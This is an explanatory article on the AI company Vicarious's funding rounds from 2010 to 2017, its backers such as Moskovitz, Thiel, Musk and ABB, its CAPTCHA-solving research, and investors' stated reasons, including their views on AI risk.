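# Vicarious's funding rounds and its technology-billionaire backers

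## Vicarious, its first backers and the 2012 Series A

Vicarious was an artificial intelligence company in the San Francisco Bay Area. D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks people can. They hoped the principles by which the brain computes would show them how. By its own count, Vicarious raised more than $250 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and many others before Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. The first investors put in money when the company had no product and no plan to have one soon.

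Phoenix was a startup founder who had run Frogmetrics, a touchscreen analytics company. In 2008 he took it through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches new companies. The World Economic Forum also lists a post at OnlySecure, which the retailer NetShops later acquired. After Frogmetrics he became Entrepreneur in Residence at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm where Thiel is a partner. Venture firms give that title to someone they stay in close contact with while he decides what company to start next, so Founders Fund knew Phoenix before Vicarious existed.

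George brought scientific expertise to Vicarious. While finishing a doctorate at Stanford, he had co-founded Numenta, a company that drew on brain research. He was its chief technology officer, and his co-founders, Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, were known for the Palm handheld computers. VentureBeat credits George with the idea of hierarchical temporal memory, a machine-learning model that mirrors some of the structure of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

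Phoenix's measure of success, as he told High (2016) in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, was a program that, given the sensory experience a person has from birth to adulthood, would learn the same concepts and end up with the same abilities. He usually contrasted this with narrow AI. In ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine*, he pointed out that although IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, anyone who wanted Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to play it would have to start over. He wanted to find a few principles, comparable to lift and thrust in flight, that an engineer could put into code, rather than simulate neurons one by one. In Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, he spoke of machines helping to cure cancer or invent fusion power in hours or days.

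The founders began with computer vision. Their model, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), borrowed ideas about how the brain's visual cortex works. It was a generative model, meaning that it described how the parts of an object produce an image. It recognised an object by finding the description that best accounted for the picture. Information therefore had to flow down from a guess about the whole object to its parts, as well as up from the pixels.

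### The "FPC" in the company's name

By August 2012 the company was calling itself Vicarious FPC Inc. The letters stand for flexible purpose corporation, a Californian legal form. ZDNet reported that investors had put in $70 million and wrongly said that the company "isn't registered as a for-profit". Stanford University's *Social Purpose Corporations* describes the form as a type of for-profit entity, and the statute clearly supports this. Section 2602 of the California Corporations Code, in the *2011 California Code*, required such a company to declare in its articles that it acts for the benefit of its own interests and those of its shareholders. It also had to name at least one further purpose, which could be a charitable or public activity open to a nonprofit, or the company's effect on its workers, customers, community or environment. The same section required the company's name to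 include "flexible purpose corporation" or an abbreviation.

The form did give directors more legal protection. Directors of an ordinary corporation run some risk of a shareholder suit if they give up profit for a cause. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Bill Analysis* (2011), written while the bill was still before the legislature, explains that directors could give weight to the special purpose, and that the law would protect them when they furthered it at the expense of returns. Changing the purpose would require approval from two-thirds of the shares of each class. But shareholders got no special right to sue a company that neglected its purpose.

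The flexible purpose corporation form allowed directors to consider things other than profit but did not require them to, as Chiodini (2014) points out in *Goodbye Flexible Purpose Corporation, Hello Social Purpose Corporation*. High's introduction to his interview mentions a decision by Vicarious "to prioritize social good over investor returns". If Vicarious made that decision, the founders and board did so by choice. The form made it lawful, and investors who bought shares had fair warning from the letters in the company's name.

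According to the law firm Adler & Colvin (2011), Governor Jerry Brown signed the FPC bill on 9 October 2011 and it took effect on 1 January 2012. Vicarious dates from 2010, so it cannot have been founded as an FPC, and in early 2011 it was called Vicarious Systems. Phoenix and George must have adopted the form in the first eight months of 2012, shortly before or during the talks over their Series A. If they converted the existing corporation, the bill as it stood in June 2011 would have required a two-thirds vote of each class of shareholders, and any early backer who already held shares would have had a vote.

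California renamed the flexible purpose corporation the "social purpose corporation" in 2015 but let existing companies keep their incorporation documents unchanged. That is why the old name appears on Vicarious's *Form 5500* (2023), a federal pension filing for 2022, the year the company was sold.

### The money of 2010 and 2011

A startup usually raises money in steps. The first and smallest investment, called seed money, pays for a handful of people to test whether an idea is promising. It often comes from "angels", individuals who invest their own money. In the rounds that follow, called Series A, B, C and so on, the company sells new shares to investors, usually for larger sums. One investor leads each round by negotiating the price and terms, and usually invests the most. The others invest on the terms the lead has agreed. Companies often announce the total and the famous investors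 but generally keep the amount each one invested private, as Vicarious did.

The size of Vicarious's first investment is the least certain of its funding figures. The Wall Street Journal put the 2010 investment at $1.2 million. The two founders appeared on Bloomberg TV on 14 February 2011, a few days after the company's public launch. In the transcript, *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems*, one of them would say only that the amount was less than $10 million, which is consistent with the Journal's figure but doesn't confirm it. He explained the modest sum by saying that an AI company needs researchers more than equipment. (The "Scott Brown" in this and other 2011 coverage is Phoenix.)

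The backers are better documented. The technology news site TechCrunch named five in a report that *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, a 2012 thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes at length:

- Founders Fund
- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had left in 2008 to start the work-management company Asana
- Adam D'Angelo, formerly Facebook's chief technology officer and by then a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora
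- Felicis Ventures, a venture capital firm
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, who returned in 2014 as lead investor

Founders Fund led the round, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others to develop image recognition* (2012). Bloomberg's presenter also named Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, alongside Thiel. Parker was at Founders Fund too, so she may have been describing the fund by its best-known partners. VentureBeat wrote in 2012 that it could find no record of angel or seed money before the Series A, but the reports from 2011 contradict this. Funding databases also list an unexplained $5 million round.

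These investors were funding a plan. Press coverage of the launch noted that the founders had nothing to demonstrate, and on Bloomberg the founders said they were still building the vision system. George said the team would first build software that understands photographs and video, then let the system act on its surroundings and learn cause and effect. Everything people call high-level intelligence would rest on that knowledge, he said. He expected the effect on robotics in about ten years and "real human-like intelligence within about 15 years", if everything went well. Fifteen years from that broadcast is 2026, which is four years after the company's sale and later than the roughly ten years in which venture funds commonly promise to return their investors' money.

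None of this seems to have put investors off. According to the same early coverage, they wanted to invest more than the founders would take. Founders have good reason to let such a story circulate, but it fits what happened the following year.

Many of the backers came from Facebook, and the presenter asked whether the technology had some use for the social network. Phoenix said it did, because Facebook was the largest photo-sharing site in the world and software that could tell what was in a picture would be valuable to it. But he doubted that this was why they had invested, and thought they were "passionate about technology that has the potential to create transformative change". Phoenix was a founder speaking for his backers on television, and in 2011 the public had little other information about their motives.

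### The Series A of August 2012

On 21 August 2012 Vicarious announced a $15 million Series A. According to the press release, which is still on Good Ventures' website (Good Ventures, 2012), Good Ventures LLC led the round. Founders Fund invested again, and Open Field Capital joined as a second institutional investor. The other participants were Steve Brown and Zarco Investment Group, both identified in the release as existing angel investors in Vicarious. D'Angelo, Felicis and Lonsdale are not listed. Vicarious did not disclose its valuation or how much each investor contributed, so the sizes of Moskovitz's and Thiel's stakes are unknown.

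Good Ventures LLC was an unusual lead investor. Moskovitz had set it up as a for-profit investment firm and pledged to donate all of its earnings to the Good Ventures Foundation, which his fiancée, Cari Tuna, ran. A foundation gets no money back from a grant, but the LLC bought shares, and any gain on them would go to the foundation. Good Ventures explains such investments on its website by saying that what matters is an organisation's "potential for impact — not its tax status". Vicarious was a flexible purpose corporation (FPC), and nonprofit groups had foreseen something like this investment when they opposed the FPC bill a year earlier, in 2011. They worried that the bill would draw resources away from existing charities, and the committee's analyst presumed they meant philanthropic money going into FPC shares.

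Moskovitz, one of the five backers named in 2011 and the founder of the lead investor, also joined the board. The seat gave him a vote on how the company used its freedom.

Investors' quotations in a press release are meant to please, which limits how much they reveal. The three in this one emphasized different things, and none mentioned a financial return. Moskovitz said that the technology could "improve all lives and revolutionize every industry", and that the intermediate technologies on the way to AI would be "immensely impactful" by themselves. The second reason is more businesslike, because it means the investment does not depend on Vicarious ever reaching AGI. Tuna said it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world", and that she and Moskovitz felt Phoenix and George shared their mission to help humanity thrive. Her remark may imply a worry about the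 wrong people building it, though she did not say so. Thiel said that Vicarious was bringing closer a future in which computers "perceive, imagine, and reason just like humans", and that Founders Fund was proud to support it, but he did not explain why such a future would be good.

Phoenix told TechCrunch he had been lucky to find investors who shared his vision of using AI to help humanity thrive, and that such talk was "very different from the language that a lot of other investors speak". The money was for more research. George said products were several years away and that the team was "not getting too excited" about them. Phoenix believed that earlier AI efforts had gone wrong when they found something that worked in one domain and kept refining it, because the technology grew narrower each time. On this view, an investor who pressed for early revenue would have damaged the technology.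 The argument suited a company without revenue, but it does explain why the founders would want backers who judged the work by something other than sales.

Moskovitz stayed with the company. Good Ventures kept Vicarious in its public list of investments, alongside a fund for dementia medicines and the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods. The last version of the Vicarious home page, which announces the sale, still lists him among its "directors and advisors". But he was talking about AI quite differently by October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. He and Tuna had become major funders of work on AI safety, and he called the technologies "really dangerous". He was also a board observer at Anthropic and had been an early donor to OpenAI. He described a constant tension in such ties, because anyone who helps to create capabilities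 may be helping to create dangerous ones, and he did not feel he had resolved it. He was speaking of those two laboratories, and his published reasons for backing Vicarious in 2012 did not mention this worry, so the interview is not good evidence that he held it then.

### How readers explained Thiel's two bets

In 2012, news of the Series A reached LessWrong, a forum where many readers took the dangers of AGI seriously and followed the Singularity Institute. The Institute was a small nonprofit that warned that a machine smarter than people could be catastrophic unless its makers first learned how to make it safe. Thiel was one of its main donors, and one reader asked how he reconciled the investment with that support.

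Nobody there knew, so the answers were guesses. One was that Thiel was rich enough to put a million here or there into whatever interested him. Another reader thought he gave to the Institute because its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was his friend. One listed several possibilities: Thiel had not reconciled backing both; he saw little risk that Vicarious would lead to self-improving AI; or he thought it would, and either expected the Institute to be ready in time or kept it as a hedge. Others suggested that owning shares would give him influence over the company's direction if things became risky, or that he saw the Institute's work as useful background research while AGI was still far off.

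A few readers doubted there was anything to reconcile. They thought Vicarious had built a decent vision system and given it a fancy name, and one of them could find no mention of recursive cortical networks outside the company's press release.

Of these guesses, the one about leverage fits Moskovitz better than Thiel, since the only board seat in the announcement was Moskovitz's. The guess that AGI was far off is consistent with George's own timetable. The two camps were also less separate than the question implies, because Vicarious had presented its work in 2011 at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. Thiel did not mention the subject in his press release statement. Phoenix did address it some years later, when ZDNet asked him about the risks. He said that AI might at some point need more time spent on its safety, "but the research is at a really early stage now".

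## The 2014 Series B: Formation 8, Musk, Zuckerberg, Kutcher and Bezos

Vicarious made its first result public on 28 October 2013, fourteen months after the Series A. It announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the strings of distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. Several researchers doubted that the result meant much. Five months later, a new group of investors, some of them famous, invested $40 million.

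### The CAPTCHA claim and its critics

In its press release, Vicarious (2013) reported success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. An attacker can manage with a much lower rate, because a program can keep trying. Stanford researchers had proposed calling a CAPTCHA scheme broken once a program solves 1% of the puzzles, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013). Phoenix said that IBM's Watson and deep neural networks, which are many-layered systems that learn from large sets of examples, "rely on brute force", and that his own software needed very little data or computing power. Moskovitz, a director and investor, said Vicarious was "at the forefront of building the first truly intelligent machines".

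The 90% figure was hard to interpret. The Kurzweil Library reproduced a chart of the company's average accuracy per character, which gives a higher figure than the share of whole puzzles solved. A program that reads 90% of letters correctly will get an eight-letter string entirely right about 43% of the time. Vicarious released a video but no paper. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, George said that publishing was "very constraining", because researchers start planning a year at a time, towards the next paper. Phoenix added that he didn't want to give spammers ideas.

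After John Bohannan, a reporter for *Science*, called the claim "unsubstantiated" in an email to the company, the founders offered him a demonstration over Skype. He sent them CAPTCHAs he had found on the internet. According to io9's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI*, the software solved one from PayPal immediately and failed on two others. One used Cyrillic letters, which Phoenix said the system had not yet learned, and the other had a background like a chessboard. Three puzzles are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures suggest that the software was less flexible than a human reader.

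Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had heard as many as 50 claims of breaking CAPTCHAs in ten years. He told Reuters that such stories had appeared every six months since 2003, a remark that also ran in The Independent's *US startup claims to have solved CAPTCHAs in a breakthrough for AI*. He thought Vicarious's accuracy was "a little on the higher end" for a CAPTCHA breaker, but he said in Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* that breaking one "does not imply the thing thinks like a human". He added that the company might be on the right track, but he didn't know.

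Yann LeCun, a leading deep learning researcher then at New York University, told Scientific American that the creators of many other impressive vision systems had published their results and used shared benchmarks so that others could compare methods. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor emeritus who had taught George when he was a doctoral student, called the result "probably a pretty good advance" but wanted to know more. Both found the software hard to judge because Vicarious had given outsiders no way to compare it with other systems, though neither said it didn't work.

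### The paper of 2017

Vicarious eventually published the method in *Science*. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach, Kansky and colleagues, 2017) describes a system, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), that recognises letters and separates them from one another in a single process. During training, the RCN builds a model of each letter from its contours and the surface inside them. George explained in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) that if part of an A is missing from a new image, the program can infer that a B is in front of it.

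The paper also clarified the 90% figure. A single model solved 66.6% of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) explains that the model reached "up to 90%" only when the team optimised it for one style. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHA puzzles, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017), so the general model was well below human accuracy, though far above the 1% at which a CAPTCHA stops being useful.

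Other researchers had already achieved higher accuracy. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues solved reCAPTCHA with a 99.8% success rate using a conventional deep network, according to *New Cognitive Deep-Learning CAPTCHA*. RCN's advantage was that it needed much less training data. It trained in minutes on a few hundred characters, while competing systems needed millions of images, George said in Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*. On a benchmark for reading text in photographs, George and colleagues reported that RCN beat deep networks with one three-hundredth of the training data. Vicarious also found that a deep network trained on CAPTCHAs did badly when the spacing between letters changed slightly, while RCN still worked.

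Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Live Science that the work showed how principles from cognitive science and neuroscience could lead to more powerful and more human-like algorithms. George called it "definitely a small step" towards general AI.

This is reasonably good evidence for the founders' idea that borrowing structure from the brain lets a machine learn from fewer examples, but much weaker evidence that they were close to building a machine that thinks. It came three and a half years after the Series B, whose investors had only the announcement, the video and whatever Vicarious showed them in private.

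### Forty million dollars, and then some more

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the round in March 2014, and The Washington Times (2014) repeated it on the 21st. VentureBeat reported that Formation 8, a venture capital firm Joe Lonsdale had co-founded, led the round. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, took part. So did the actor Ashton Kutcher, through his fund A-Grade Investments, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm*. ("Fake Steve Jobs" is Kutcher, who had played Jobs in a film.) They joined Thiel's Founders Fund and Moskovitz's Good Ventures as backers.

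In some accounts, one of the celebrities led the round. The subtitle of Clifford's *The Robots Are Coming*, an article for the magazine Entrepreneur, calls Zuckerberg and Kutcher "both lead investors", and Clifford passed on reports that Musk was one too. Phoenix confirmed Formation 8's participation to Entrepreneur but would not comment on whether Musk was involved. Who led the round matters because Zuckerberg, Musk and Kutcher probably accepted terms that Lonsdale's firm had agreed with the founders.

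Phoenix told the Journal that the next milestone was software that understood textures as well as objects. A computer that understood both "chair" and "ice" could then respond to a request for a chair made of ice, even if it had never seen one. This follows because RCN treats an object's outline and surface separately. Phoenix did not expect a profit any time soon. A few months earlier, he had told Scientific American that the company didn't expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

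The timing favoured the founders. In January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a British company also trying to build general AI, for a reported $400 million. Zuckerberg had talked about AI at length on Facebook's earnings call the same month, according to Adweek's *Mark Zuckerberg Lives Vicarious-ly With Investment In AI Company*. He invested in Vicarious even though LeCun, whom Facebook had hired to run a new AI laboratory, had publicly criticised the company's best-known result.

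In early April four more technology founders joined the Series B. Vicarious (2020) lists them on its website, under a much later date, as Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of the business software company Salesforce. The company called their money an "additional shot of capital" but did not disclose the amount, so its total funding can't be calculated exactly. The individual investors' stakes in the Series B don't seem to be public either.

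The new backers were good publicity. Years later, Vicarious still listed Bezos, Musk, Zuckerberg and Benioff first among the investors on its home page, though their position on the list doesn't show how much they invested.

### What the backers said about their reasons

Lonsdale gave the most conventional explanation. He told the Journal that companies behind a fundamental technological breakthrough "often come to define entire industries", and that he believed Vicarious could become one of them. Venture capital usually depends on such companies, because most investments return little and a few very large successes pay for the rest. Lonsdale also knew the company better than most, since he had invested in it by 2011.

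Phoenix's dates seem a poor fit for a venture fund, but a backer could profit without AGI. The sale of DeepMind had just shown that a large technology company would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a research team. Despite his doubts, von Ahn saw another way to profit. He told Scientific American that even if the approach proved a dead end, computer vision "has applications", such as helping a self-driving car spot pedestrians.

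Zuckerberg didn't explain his investment himself. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that it was personal and that Facebook had no interest in using the software. There was reason to ask, because Phoenix had argued in 2011 that image recognition would be valuable to the social network. The denial is plausible, since Facebook was building its own laboratory, but it doesn't explain why Zuckerberg invested. He and Kutcher had invested together before, in a $4 million round for the education company Panorama in October 2013, according to Entrepreneur. Perhaps one introduced the other to Vicarious, though neither has said so. Kutcher declined to comment.

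None of the four who joined in April seems to have given a reason in public either. Phoenix told ZDNet that all the investors understood AI to be "the next major fundamental technology", with a greater effect on the world than the car, the telephone or the personal computer. He may well have pitched the company to them that way, but his statement doesn't establish what persuaded Bezos or Benioff.

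Bryan Johnson was more forthcoming. He had founded the payments company Braintree, which PayPal bought for $800 million in 2013. In October 2014 he announced the OS Fund, with $100 million of his own money. It had already backed seven companies, including Vicarious, one that planned to mine asteroids and another that aimed to extend human life to 120 years. Johnson told Fortune that he wanted to take a company "from ‘crazy’ to ‘viable’". He said too few people and too little money were going into such goals. He hoped to make money but avoided startups that cared more about commercial success than about deeper problems in society.

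Johnson said an investor in ordinary software might expect one success in ten, whereas his own rate might be one in a hundred or one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, an investor who makes equal bets breaks even only if the single success returns a hundred times the amount invested in it. Johnson's seven investments totaled $15 million, an average of a little over $2 million each. The size of his stake in Vicarious, like the others, is unknown, but it must have been well under $15 million. It is also unclear whether he bought it in the Series B.

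### Musk's reason, and whether it holds up

Musk did not respond to the Journal in March. On 17 June 2014 he explained his investments in DeepMind and Vicarious in a CNBC interview, which Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. Musk said "it's not from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return". He liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on" because he thought AI could be dangerous.

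Musk's example was the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system sets out to exterminate humanity. He seems to have meant that its makers didn't intend this, since he then quoted the comedy group Monty Python's line "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition." Fortune (2017) also quoted him as saying in the interview that people should try to make sure the outcomes are "good, not bad". When a presenter asked which of the dangers he could do something about, Musk said he didn't know.

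Buying shares in Vicarious made some sense as a way of learning about AI, because an investor could hope to meet the founders and see demonstrations that outsiders could not. The company was unusually secretive: it had published nothing about how its software worked, and the Journal reported that it would not disclose its exact address for fear of corporate espionage. How much Musk was entitled to see would have depended on the terms of his investment, which are not public. Large investors in startups often negotiate a right to regular reports, and directors see much more. Moskovitz had a board seat, but there is no public sign that Musk did.

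It is harder to argue that the investment gave Musk influence over Vicarious. A shareholder with a small stake and no board seat can offer advice, and founders may listen if it comes from Musk, but he can't stop a research project. Vicarious's status as a flexible purpose corporation wouldn't have given him any special right to sue either. A sale could also end the arrangement, as Musk had just seen. He held shares in DeepMind until Google bought it, which left him with no particular right to know what went on inside Google.

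Musk may never have thought that owning shares was enough. In his explanation on CNBC, he said he wanted to watch, but he did not say that watching would make anything safer. Later in 2014 he described AI as probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence and said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes these remarks. It was published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined.

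Readers of the forum LessWrong, who had puzzled over Thiel's investment two years earlier, discussed the interview. One objected that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research and no safety engineering, and that Musk's good intentions did nothing to improve the result if he worried about unsafe AI and then paid people to develop it. Another wondered how investing would help anyone monitor AI, but supposed that the two companies might tell shareholders things they didn't tell the public. A third accepted the objection but still thought the interview was good news, because a famous businessman was asking how to prevent dangerous AI, while most arguments were still about whether it could be dangerous at all. This reader thought Musk might go on to fund work on the problem.

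They also disagreed about the choice of film. Some feared that talk of *The Terminator* would persuade intelligent people that the worry rested on imagining machines as villains. One reader said he had dismissed the subject for that reason until he came across a better argument. Others replied that an inaccurate but familiar story was a reasonable place to start.

The strength of the objection about funding depends on what would have happened without Musk. Vicarious had reportedly turned money away in 2011, and by 2014 it could choose among billionaires. If someone else would gladly have bought his shares, his money added little to the risk, and keeping watch did almost no harm. But his name may have helped Vicarious more than his money did. Bezos, Yang, Friis and Benioff invested within about three weeks of the news that Musk and Zuckerberg had invested. No one has said that the first announcement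 attracted them, but a company hoping to attract investors and staff would certainly have welcomed it. A backer who wants only to observe can't easily avoid giving that kind of help.

The founders were much less worried than Musk. When ZDNet asked Phoenix about the risks, he pointed out that early steam engines had inspired scare stories about machines coming to life and taking over towns, and nanotechnology and DNA sequencing had also caused scares. He accepted that every new technology has real dangers, and his answer was to test it during development to make sure that "it's safe and it behaves as you expect it to". He thought anything beyond that could wait because the research was still young.

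Phoenix's position fit his timetable, since ZDNet put the company's first full product as late as 2031, and a program that reads distorted letters threatens nobody. But testing protects people only from failures that show up in the tests, and Musk was worried about an outcome the makers had not thought to look for. Postponing the work also assumes there will be enough time for it once capable systems are close.

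Nothing the founders said publicly over the next few years suggests that Musk's concern changed their minds. When a reporter asked George in 2017 what he would say to people uneasy about robots with human-like abilities, he replied, "This is going to be the march of technology," WGBH reported.

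## Industrial and venture money, 2014–2017: ABB, Samsung, Wipro and Khosla Ventures

Musk could buy shares in Vicarious just to keep an eye on AI because he was spending his own money. An industrial company, by contrast, usually invests in startups through a corporate venture arm, which has to show its parent some benefit. The benefit may be profit, but it may also be early access to a technology, knowledge of a new market or the chance to buy the startup later. Investors call an investment made for these other benefits a strategic investment.

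Girish Nadkarni ran the venture arm of ABB, a Swiss maker of power equipment and industrial robots. He explained his approach to the trade publication Global Venturing (2013) the year before he invested in Vicarious. His unit often invested in startups with the idea that ABB might acquire them once their technology was proven, but he never asked for special rights. A right of first refusal for ABB might deter other bidders, and the startup would then sell for less if ABB decided not to buy it. Founders with good prospects would avoid such an investor, leaving Nadkarni with those who worried about finding a buyer at all.

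He also judged success by more than profit. ABB had written off its investment in GreenVolts, a solar company, but Nadkarni still thought it made sense "to dip a toe as an insurance policy". ABB couldn't ignore solar power, and the stake had cost less than an acquisition. The same reasoning would justify a few million dollars for AI that might one day control factory robots, though he didn't describe the Vicarious investment that way at the time.

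### ABB, November 2014

ABB announced its investment on 6 November 2014, about seven months after Bezos and the other late investors joined the Series B. Phoenix told VentureBeat that the whole round came to $12 million, the same figure given in Vicarious's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nadkarni said that ABB's share was less than $10 million (Shepard, 2014, *ABB VC Unit Invests in Vicarious Artificial Intelligence*).

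If both figures are right, other investors put in more than $2 million. *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious* (Tobe, 2014) calls ABB the sole investor, which is probably a mistake, since VentureBeat and Shepard both mention others, though neither names them. The venture capital firm DCVC may have been one of them, since it dates its first investment in Vicarious to 2014, but it could also have bought its shares in the spring.

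Sources also disagree about what to call the round. Tobe called it a Series C, while Startup Intros' database entry *Series B funding round for Vicarious raising $12M in November 2014* (2014) lists it as a Series B. Vicarious called its 2017 round the Series C, so it can't have thought of this one that way. Most likely, the company extended its Series B by selling more shares a few months after the main investors bought theirs.

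Nadkarni invested because he saw complementary strengths in the two companies. In the press release from ABB (2014), he said that ABB had installed more than 250,000 industrial robots around the world. He added that robots could already do many jobs that were difficult or unsafe for people, and that combining them with AI offered "great opportunities for the future". Tobe reported that ABB hoped for help with machine learning and with robots that could work alongside people and communicate with them.

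None of this committed Vicarious to a product. ABB described its money as support for "long term research" on vision, language and motor control. Nadkarni said the technology was "still in an R&D phase" and that early results were very positive. He had a much clearer commercial use in mind than Musk or Zuckerberg had described, but in public he seemed just as willing to wait for one.

### Samsung and Wipro, spring 2015

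The venture arms of Samsung Electronics and Wipro, an Indian IT services company, followed in the spring of 2015. Phoenix said each had invested "millions" of dollars but less than $20 million, according to *Samsung, Wipro Follow Jeff Bezos in Funding AI Startup Vicarious*.

Wipro's stake was probably far below that ceiling. Its venture fund invested $24.5 million in nine startups, including Vicarious, between 2015 and 2017, according to an SEC filing cited in Inc42's *The Wipro Venture Fund Is Focussed On Niche Technology Startups*. That averages $2.7 million each. One of the nine, the software firm Drivestream, received $5 million, according to Business Standard's *Wipro Venture arm invests in two Silicon Valley tech firms* (2015), which would lower the average for the other eight to about $2.4 million. No similar figures for Samsung seem to be public.

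Neither company appears to have explained publicly why it chose Vicarious in 2015, but both have described the purpose of their venture arms. Wipro Ventures, which counts Vicarious as one of its first two investments, wanted to be the "connective tissue" between startups and Wipro's customers. The startups would gain clients, and the clients would get early access to new technology at less risk. Vicarious had nothing to sell to those clients yet, but Wipro told the SEC that it was building products around industrial robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, so it had its own use for computer vision.

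Samsung was looking for new sources of growth as its smartphone business weakened. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Group hunts world for new technologies* (2015) lists Vicarious among the group's investments. In the article, a Samsung official said the group was looking for places where it could "secure future technologies with little spending". The official was explaining the whole portfolio, which also included a battery company and a maker of home robots. Samsung's venture arm had earlier backed chip and display technologies that later helped the group's main businesses.

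Samsung apparently invested again later. In 2018 Samsung NEXT, another of the group's investment units, launched the Q Fund for young AI companies and said it was proud to have invested in Vicarious. A director of the unit told VentureBeat that the fund would invest around $1 million in each company. The fund's managers gave the clearest statement of what anyone at Samsung looked for in such companies. They said they put technical quality ahead of revenue models, and that a startup's citations in the research literature were more likely to convince them than its pilot projects.

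Phoenix gave two accounts of what the industrial partners were for. On its website, Vicarious (2020) quotes him calling the technology "a very long-term bet" that he wanted to connect with the long-term bets of big companies. The partnerships were supposed to turn research into products and teach Vicarious how to develop its technology better. But he told ZDNet that partners like Samsung and ABB made sense because some ways to make robots and devices smarter were "much more imminent" than general AI. The two accounts are compatible if the partners could use parts of the system long before the whole was ready.

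He still insisted that research came before products. He told ZDNet that Vicarious would inevitably find pieces of its work that it could "slice off and license", but that any product would be a side effect and "that doesn't drive the research that we do here". In April 2016 he described the value the company would create on the way to AGI as "exhaust", High reported. ZDNet wrote that the first full product might not appear until 2031.

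### Khosla Ventures and the sceptics, July 2017

Fifteen months after that interview, Vicarious announced a $50 million Series C led by Khosla Ventures. Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had founded the firm in 2004 to back what it calls breakthrough technologies. The firm would profit if its shares in Vicarious rose in value, whereas ABB and Samsung also had robots and phones that the technology might improve.

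Khosla said robots had been dexterous enough for a wide range of tasks for over a decade, but were held back by their reliance on "expensive hand-coded software and high-precision mechanical parts". He thought Vicarious's software would "help change that". A robot that follows a fixed program has to put its gripper in exactly the right place every time, so both the machine and everything around it must be precise. If it could see where an object is and correct its own movements, it could manage with cheaper parts and less programming.

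Sven Strohband, Khosla Ventures' chief technology officer, said Vicarious's approach let robots behave "in smarter and more human-like ways" than others did. He also joined Vicarious's board, where Moskovitz already sat.

Khosla may have backed the company before the Series C. Tobe listed him among its backers in November 2014, but that is weak evidence because the same short article seems to be wrong about ABB being the only investor. Phoenix told VentureBeat that some earlier investors had joined the Series C but wouldn't say which.

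Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* reported that some unnamed sceptics considered Vicarious's lack of published papers a red flag, while others pointed to its many years of secretive research without a product. The first complaint resembles LeCun's about the CAPTCHA result, and the company partly answered it with its paper in *Science* about three months after the funding round. In the meantime, it had also shown software that learned to play the Atari game Breakout. The program worked out cause and effect in the game, with the aim of coping when someone rearranged the screen, but it was another demonstration rather than a product.

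Phoenix responded to the second complaint by saying that Vicarious had always planned to build commercial products, and that getting there took "a lot of applied research". He said the company was "on the cusp" of field tests with customers, and that the $50 million would be enough to bring a product to market. He imagined robots packing warehouse orders or helping to prepare food, and expected them to reuse a skill, such as picking up an object, in similar tasks.

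Phoenix's reply fits poorly with his earlier statement to ZDNet that products were a side effect and didn't guide the research, although the founders had talked about applications, including robotics, since 2011. Perhaps he only ever meant that products would come eventually. Even so, the products promised to investors in 2017 were much closer than those ZDNet had reported, and sceptics could now check the claim.

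### Robots for hire

In March 2020 Vicarious (2020) announced that its first robot lines were running and serving several companies in North America. It said it had helped the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the logistics company Pitney Bowes with "mission-critical work". Phoenix had been broadly right that a product was within reach. But the company's stated funding had meanwhile risen from about $120 million to over $150 million, so it probably needed more money than Khosla's round provided, or at least raised more.

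Vicarious installed and ran the robots itself, and customers paid for each part the robots produced. By the company's account, manufacturers priced an average industrial robot for 17.5 years of work, at 16 hours a day and six days a week. That suits a car factory, where a robot can weld the same body for years. A business that needs a robot for a product it will make for only one year would use less than 6% of the robot's working life, and would then have to pay engineers to program it for something else. Vicarious claimed that its software made it cheap to switch a robot to a new job, since robots could use the same library of skills to pack makeup, assemble circuit boards or stack boxes.

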